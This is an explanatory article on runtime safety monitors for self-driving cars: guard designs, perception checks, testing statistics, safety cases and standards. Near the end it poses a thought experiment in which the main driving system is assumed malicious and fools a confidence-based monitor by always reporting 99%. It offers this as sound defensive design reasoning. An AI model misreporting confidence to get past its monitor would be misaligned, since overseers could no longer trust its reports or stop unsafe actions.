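Because the method is plain geometry, the researchers could calculate how tall an obstacle must be for the guard to detect it at a given distance, and therefore how fast the car can go and still always stop in time. For a simulated car that could brake at 7.5 metres per second squared, the limit was 17.71 metres per second (64 km/h) with an obstacle 75 centimetres tall. That corresponds to a guaranteed detection range of about 21 metres, compared with the lidar's nominal range of 100 metres. The researchers assumed a processing delay of 0.01 seconds. The worst delays they measured add up to nearly 0.05 seconds, which would lower the limit only to about 17.4 metres per second.

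The researchers tested the guard by deleting a stopped vehicle from the main system's output. Below the speed limit, the results matched those of a car that braked from the first moment, but above it there were more collisions. They also ran the obstacle detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo, which contained 7,565 obstacles that the car could have hit. The detector passed an automatic check for 7,402 of them. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and judged that the detector had not missed any. Most had failed the check because their labelled boxes were too large.

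The simulated car's speed limit depends heavily on the weather. By the researchers' rule of thumb, haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth of its clear-weather range and dense fog to a hundredth, which would lower the limit to about 12 metres per second in haze and under 4 in dense fog.

The guarantee covers only obstacles that the main system has missed and that are stationary or moving away. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps in front of the car. The guard brakes until the main system detects the deer, then releases the brakes, even if the car goes on to hit it. They chose this because the main system may have a reason to hit the deer, such as avoiding a worse crash with another vehicle. But this means the guard does nothing about a wrong label or forecast. They list the Tempe crash among those that motivated their work, yet Uber's software had detected the woman more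 than five seconds before impact, so by their rule the guard would probably not have braked.

### Making the main system supply the evidence

Jackson and colleagues propose *Certified Control*, a design that uses the main system's sophisticated perception without relying on it for safety. Before each action, the main system must submit a *certificate* containing the proposed action and a selection of sensor readings as evidence that the action is safe. The sensors sign their readings digitally, so the main system can choose among them but can't alter them. A small checker then checks whether the evidence is sufficient. It can be small because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one, as with a jigsaw puzzle.

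To continue along its lane, the car submits lidar points that cover the lane ahead. The checker tests three things:

1. Every point is at least the stopping distance away.
2. The points reach both edges of the lane and its full height.
3. The gaps between neighbouring points are small.

A lidar beam travels in a straight line, so each distant point shows that nothing blocked the beam on the way. If the points are dense enough, an obstacle larger than a certain size cannot fit between them.

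The team tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car, using falling confetti as snow. The main system left the confetti out of its certificate, and the checker let the car drive on because the remaining points were still dense enough. The team then made the main system wrongly filter out plastic cables that stood for fallen branches. This left a hole in the points, so the checker rejected the certificate. The checker is 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the main system's part, and the team proved the checker correct by hand.

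The certificate shows that the lane is clear but not what will happen next. In Tempe, the woman was only partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact. A certificate for that lane could have been valid until about then, when the car was already too close to stop. Braking then would still have reduced the impact speed. The checker also can't tell a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and it may miss a tall, very thin object.

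### Guards in layers

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest placing a second system between the main system and the emergency brake. In their example, the main system plans to drive over what it has classified as a cardboard box, and the emergency system brakes hard when the car gets close to it. An intermediate safety system could have classified the object as possibly hazardous earlier and made the car change lanes.

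The intermediate system is meant to make hard braking rarer. It builds its own world model with machine learning, so nobody can prove that it works, but it doesn't have to guarantee safety because the emergency brake is still there. If the main system's mistakes would trigger the emergency brake once every 1,000 hours and the intermediate system handles 90% of them first, hard braking happens once every 10,000 hours.

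Designers could also add several emergency systems, for example one for highways and one for city streets, and a selector that activates the right one. The selector would itself have to interpret the scene, but Bloomfield and Rushby think this task is simple enough for machine learning to do adequately.

### Acting on the worst plausible estimate

A guard can also correct the perception software's estimates before the controller acts on them. Miao, Darir and Mitra (*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, 2026) did this for a simulated car that followed another vehicle and kept to its lane. They used recorded pairs of true and estimated positions to train a network to predict which true positions could have produced each estimate. The controller then acts on the riskiest of these. For example, if the software estimates a gap of 30 metres and the network's predictions range from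 24 to 33 metres, the controller acts as if the gap were 24 metres.

The tests covered 54 scenarios with different roads, weather and controllers. The car was safe in all of them when it had perfect information. With the perception software's estimates, it crashed or left its lane in all 45 scenarios with bad weather and was safe in the other nine. The correction made 33 of the 45 safe, and the car took on average only 2.8% longer to finish than with perfect information.

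The proof that the method is safe assumes that the true situation is always among those the network lists. This assumption failed at some point in all 12 scenarios that stayed unsafe. On test data, the list included the true situation 91.2% of the time. A car makes many estimates during a journey, so the proof will often not apply to the whole journey.

The correction also relies on ranking the possibilities by risk, so that an action that is safe for the riskiest one is safe for the rest. That works for a gap, since a car that can stop within 24 metres can stop within 33. It doesn't work for every question of meaning. If the car can't tell whether a stop sign is real or a picture on a motorway billboard, neither stopping nor driving on is safe in both cases.

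### Commands that lead to a dead end

An action can be safe now and still leave the vehicle without a good option later. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) describes a guard for such cases. The simulated car has to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach its goal before its fuel runs out. Before the car carries out a command, the guard simulates several steps ahead and rejects the command if it would make the car unsafe or the mission impossible. The car then keeps to its lane and slows down instead.

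In 108 runs with faulty commands, the car completed 44% of its missions without a guard. A Simplex-based guard that checked only driving safety also achieved 44% and detected none of the faulty missions. The new guard raised the completion rate to 73%. It needed to look about four steps ahead, because it reacted too late with only one or two. At four steps, it also rejected 8% of the good commands in runs without faults.

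The fallback had already started in all 30 runs that still failed. The guard detected the problem late or not at all in only 9 of them. In the other 21, it detected the problem in time but had no adequate way to recover. Tsai and Hariri put the faults directly into the commands, so these results don't show how the guard would perform with a wrong world model.

### What an intervention costs

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes the ideal monitor as one that makes the system safer without making it less available. In practice, guards usually have drawbacks. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) acknowledges that the responses RSS requires can make the ride less comfortable and use more fuel. Some of the later versions reviewed in *eRSS-RAMP* (2024) try to make RSS less cautious, while others extend it to pedestrians and blocked views. Even when there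 were no faults, Perception Simplex braked somewhat more than the main system alone. In Certified Control, a bug that invalidates the certificate can block a safe action.

Needless braking can also be dangerous. According to the RSS formula, a driver 30 metres behind at 72 km/h is too close to be sure of stopping in time if a guard brakes the car in front at full force.

A guard may also interrupt a better plan, for instance by braking just as the main system is about to steer around an obstacle. Uber avoided such conflicts in Tempe by keeping Volvo's emergency braking off, which left the car without an independent guard. The rule that Perception Simplex applies to the deer also avoids some of these conflicts, but it does not protect against a bad plan.

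### When stopping safely takes comprehension

All these guards need a safe fallback. Most of them brake, but the Cruise accident in San Francisco shows that braking isn't enough. The car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over. Pulling over was itself a safety response, since a car that stays in a traffic lane may cause another crash, but it was the wrong one because the software hadn't determined that she was under the car.

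Probably none of the guards described here would have prevented the dragging. A lidar certificate could have been valid, because it covers the lane ahead and not the space under the car. Perception Simplex's guarantee excludes obstacles close to the sensor, within 3.9 metres in the simulated car, unless extra sensors cover that area. RSS and the mission-level guard would have needed a world model that included the woman under the car.

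A cruder rule might have prevented the harm by requiring the car to stay where it was after any impact until a human had checked it. The software had detected the impact and misjudged only its type, so it could have followed this rule without recognising what it had hit. But the same rule would leave a car standing in a motorway lane after it clipped a traffic cone. The designers would have to decide which danger is worse, or have the car tell the two situations apart.

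## How would one show that a monitor works?

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms when errors are rare. If 100 in a million of a car's interpretations are wrong, a monitor that catches 90% of them and raises a false alarm on 1% of the right ones gives 90 genuine alarms and 9,999 false ones. Improving the driving software makes the ratio worse. If it reduces the wrong interpretations to 10 in a million, the same monitor gives 9 genuine alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

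To test whether a problem persists, the monitor can, for example, check each interpretation three times in a row and raise an alarm only if all three checks find the problem.

| Rule | Genuine alarms | False alarms | Share that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Three checks, errors independent | 73 | 1 | 99% |
| Three checks, each false result has a 50% chance of recurring at the next check | 73 | 2,500 | 3% |

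The last row is closer to practice, because whatever caused a false alarm, such as a reflection, is usually still there a tenth of a second later. Genuine alarms tend to recur too, so 73 is probably too low. At ten checks a second, waiting for two extra checks also delays the response by 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 20 metres per second travels 4 metres.

Bloomfield and colleagues tested a self-driving golf cart that had no such rule. Its software sometimes judged an object at a safe distance to be too close, and a single braking command brought the cart to a complete halt, even if the next reading was right. They proposed that the cart should react only to several consecutive braking commands.

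A car can also match its response to the strength of the evidence. After a single alarm, the probability that the interpretation is wrong is only 0.9%, so a response is worthwhile only if the harm it would prevent is at least 112 times the harm it causes. Easing off the accelerator may meet that condition when an emergency stop doesn't. In the third row of the table, the ratio has to be only about 35, so the car could slow gently at the first alarm and brake harder if the alarm persists.

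*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) evaluates monitors for a camera-based aircraft landing system and reports three figures for each monitor instead of one accuracy score. The safety gain is the danger the monitor removes, the residual hazard is the danger that remains, and the availability cost is the useful service the monitor blocks. In the simplest version of the example above, these are 90 errors caught, 10 errors missed and 9,999 correct interpretations rejected.

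### Where the right answer comes from

All these figures depend on knowing which interpretations were wrong. A technician can check an airspeed sensor against a more accurate instrument, but no such instrument exists for checking what a scene means, so testers rely on human labels, simulators or what happens later.

Human labels are the most common source of ground truth. Fu and colleagues watched more than ten hours of road-test videos and compared each street with the car's own display of its surroundings. An observer can spot errors such as a traffic light missing from the display. But when the driver took over, the observer had to judge how serious the error was by imagining what the car would have done without the takeover. Labels also cover only what the labellers look for. Someone who checked the labels "tow truck" and "pickup" in Phoenix would have marked both as right without recording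 that one vehicle was towing the other.

The choice of examples also matters, because a monitor that always raises an alarm would get a perfect score on a test set with no safe plans. Yu and colleagues compared monitors of a driving model with people's judgements of whether its plans were safe. One of their test sets, a collection of challenging cases, contained no safe plans, so they reported only the number of alarms for that set.

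Testers know the true scene in a simulator, but the scene may be unrealistic. Bloomfield and colleagues tested their golf cart in a virtual street and on rollers in a laboratory, where it faced a panel with a picture of a car. In the laboratory, the object detector often labelled the panel a "bed", probably because of the white space around the car. The lidar, which was part of the cart's safety monitor, sometimes failed to detect an obstacle in the camera's blind spot, and the testers had to move the obstacle before the lidar triggered the brakes. Neither problem had appeared in the virtual street. The virtual tests also weren't repeatable, because the simulator's timing varied from run to run.

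Simulators are even weaker for projection, because simulated pedestrians move according to a model that someone wrote or trained. A forecast that matches that model may still be wrong about how real people move.

Later observation avoids that problem and can also settle some questions of comprehension. If a van labelled "parked" drives off ten seconds later, the label was probably wrong. A single outcome, though, is weak evidence of whether a forecast's probabilities were right. A monitor that makes the car brake also changes the outcome, so if the car stops and nothing happens, the alarm may have prevented a collision or been false.

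### Injecting faults

Natural failures are rare, so engineers often introduce faults into a system deliberately, which is called *fault injection*. They then measure the *coverage*, the share of these faults that the system's safety mechanisms handle correctly. *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) describes how to combine such experiments with estimates of how often faults occur to predict how dependable the system will be.

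The prediction's accuracy depends on how closely the injected faults match real ones. In *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, Popov and Strigini (2010) contrast cosmic rays with programming mistakes. Engineers can test a computer against cosmic rays by exposing it to stronger radiation of the same kind. Faults then occur more often but in the same mix, so the measured coverage should be about right. To test it against programming mistakes, engineers have to invent the mistakes, and the chance of catching an invented one may be unrelated to the chance of catching a real one. This method may even rank products wrongly. Popov and Strigini still consider fault injection useful for debugging and as a minimum test that a product must pass.

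Wrong interpretations, like programming mistakes, can arise from perfectly good data. Injecting noise or blocking a camera doesn't reproduce this, because it changes the data and so gives a monitor something to detect. Injecting the wrong interpretation directly comes closer. Bansal and colleagues did this when they tested their guard by deleting a stopped vehicle from the main system's output. But the lidar data still showed that vehicle clearly, whereas a vehicle that software misses by itself may be hard to detect with any sensor.

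A better substitute is to make the scene difficult and let the system make its own mistakes. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) did this with a pedestrian detector. The detector fell short of its safety requirement in 31 of 100 difficult runs, and the monitor gave a warning in 29 of those 31. In one run, glare made the detector miss a clearly visible pedestrian for 12 consecutive frames. The monitor caught this because a person it had been tracking nearby had vanished without leaving the area. The testers still chose the conditions, so the result doesn't cover mistakes with causes they didn't think of.

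### How many tests are enough?

In 100 ordinary runs, the same monitor raised no false alarms. That doesn't mean its false-alarm rate is zero. If the true rate per run is p and the runs are independent, the probability of n runs without a false alarm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For 100 runs, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate is about 3%. *Taming Silent Failures* gives 3.6%, which matches a slightly stricter calculation. If each run lasted a minute, a 3% rate would mean nearly two false alarms an hour. The missed-detection rate is even less certain. Two misses in 31 failures is 6%, but the 95% upper bound is about 19%.

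To support a claim that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of wrong interpretations, testers need to show that it catches every one of about 300 wrong interpretations. If one interpretation in 10,000 is wrong, they have to collect about three million interpretations to find that many. They also have to check the interpretations that raised no alarm, because any misses are among them. If the monitor misses even one of the 300, they can claim only that it misses fewer than about 1.6%.

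The trials also have to be independent and typical of real driving. Three hundred images of one cyclist crossing one street are closer to a single trial than to 300. Bloomfield and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to show through driving alone that a whole car is safe. The lower figure follows from the same formula. Human driving in the United States results in roughly one death per 100 million miles, so a car would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse.

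### Testing a monitor on the main system's failures

A tempting shortcut is to test the main system and the monitor separately and multiply their failure rates. Suppose the main system misses one person in 1,000 and the monitor misses one in 100. If their errors were independent, both would miss one person in 100,000. But, as with separately built interpreters, the people that one misses are often hard for the other to detect too. The correct calculation is:

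P(undetected error) = P(main system is wrong) × P(monitor misses it, given that the main system is wrong)

If the main system misses one person in 1,000 and the monitor misses 1% of people in general, they would both miss one person in 100,000 if their misses were independent. But if the monitor misses 40% of the people that the main system misses, they both miss one person in 2,500, which is forty times as many. This can't be calculated from the monitor's 1% miss rate. Popov and Strigini point out that a monitor's coverage can't even be defined without specifying the system it monitors.

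Averaging over different conditions can hide the same problem. Suppose a car drives equally by day and by night:

- By day, the main system is wrong 0.1% of the time and the monitor catches 95% of its errors.
- By night, the main system is wrong 2% of the time and the monitor catches 50%.

The monitor catches only 52% of all errors, although its day and night catch rates average 72.5%. About 95% of the errors happen at night, when its catch rate is lower.

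The conditional miss rate also changes whenever the main system does. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, measured this in a driving simulator. A neural network drove the car, and a separate monitor used lidar and non-learned software to trigger emergency braking. They saved the network at five stages of its training and tested each version in 2,400 scenarios. First they recorded each drive without the monitor, up to any crash. Then they replayed the drives that crashed, which can't be done on a real street, and enabled the monitor's brakes for the last two seconds before the crash to see whether the monitor would have prevented it.

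The table compares two versions of the network in heavy traffic.

| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per kilometre without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of crashes the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per kilometre with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The later version was safer on its own, but with the monitor it crashed 18% more often than the earlier version did. It had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could have prevented, and a larger share of its remaining crashes were too hard for the monitor to prevent. An engineer who reused the monitor's old catch rate would have underestimated the new crash rate by 39%, averaged over all traffic levels.

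These cars crashed far more often than any real one, and Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can happen, not as evidence of how common it is. The result still means that developers have to test the monitor and the main system together after every update. Some monitors are built for one main system from the start. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026), for instance, trains a monitor directly on whether a particular detector has missed a person.

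### What goes into a safety case

No single test is enough, so manufacturers combine many kinds of evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) provide templates for such arguments. Their template for a monitored component rests on four claims:

1. The component that uses machine learning performs well enough.
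2. The monitor detects when the component leaves the conditions in which it is safe.
3. The recovery action, such as slowing down, then brings the system back to safety in time.
4. The first three claims together make the system safe.

The last claim is the hardest to support. For example, it fails if the monitor and the component depend on the same faulty data. The template therefore also lists *defeaters*, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim. The monitor may react too slowly, or it may intervene so often that it makes the rest of the system less safe. The engineers have to answer each defeater or weaken the claim. They also need figures for the safety case that tests usually don't provide. If a test shows that a detector finds 87% of traffic lights, they still can't tell how often the car will run a red one.

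The standards let the manufacturer decide much about how to show that a monitor works. ISO 21448 calls for a search for triggering conditions and for criteria that define an acceptable response to them. For a monitor meant to deal with low sun, the evidence might be tests in low sun in which it raised the alarm early enough for the car to stop.

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case but doesn't prescribe particular tests. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), a draft of the standard required manufacturers to support claims about perception with at least the false-negative rate (how often the system misses real objects) and the false-positive rate (how often it reports objects that don't exist). Neither is the conditional miss rate needed to show that a monitor works. Whoever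 writes the safety case also has to define what "safe" means, according to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). The scope of the 2023 edition, published online by ANSI, the American standards institute, describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient.

UL 4600 also requires *safety performance indicators*, which Kane and Koopman describe as measurements that reveal when a claim in the safety case is false. Suppose the claim is that a monitor misses at most 10% of wrong labels. Engineers check a random sample of recordings from cars in service and find 40 wrong labels, 8 of which the monitor missed. If the claim were true, 8 or more misses would occur only about 4% of the time, so the claim probably needs revising. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) found no published template for connecting such indicators and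 runtime monitors to a safety case. The University of York's guidance also recommends monitoring the assumptions behind the safety case, such as the minimum light that a camera needs.

*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are insufficient for the higher levels of automation, and adds UL 4600 and ISO 5083 to fill the gap. In the United States, a bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require safety cases for autonomous trucks that operate across state lines. According to ULSE, the organisation behind UL 4600, manufacturers would have to show that these trucks are at least as safe as trucks without automated driving.

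### What checks the monitor?

A monitor can be wrong too, and a second monitor that checks the first would also need checking. One way to end this chain is to make the last checker simple enough to verify completely, as Jackson and colleagues did with their 32-line program. In their template, Bloomfield, Fletcher and their co-authors likewise keep machine learning out of the monitor, because the monitor needs stronger assurance than the component it checks.

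Koopman, Kane and Black suggest a thought experiment to test whether safety depends on the checker alone. Engineers assume that the main system knows every detail of the design and tries to cause as much harm as it can. If it could cause harm despite the checker, safety also depends on the main system, and engineers have to build it to a correspondingly high standard.

A monitor that relies on the main system's stated confidence fails this test, because a malicious system could always report 99%. A guard that takes its distances from the main system's world model fails too. Jackson and colleagues' checker does better, because the main system can't alter the signed readings, but it only has to show that a lane is clear. No comparably simple program can show that a van is parked rather than waiting, so a monitor for that kind of error has to interpret the scene itself, and the evidence that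 it works will be statistical.

Assessors then have to judge whether the evidence is good enough. Koopman's *Independence and Safety* describes the rules in UL 4600 that are meant to keep them impartial. Assessors must not have worked on the design, must report to sufficiently separate managers and must disclose conflicts of interest. For life-critical systems, an outside body must also accredit their independence. These rules protect against pressure and pride, but they don't help when assessors and designers have overlooked the same thing. For example, an assessor who has never thought of a pickup being towed at an angle won't notice that the tests left it out.
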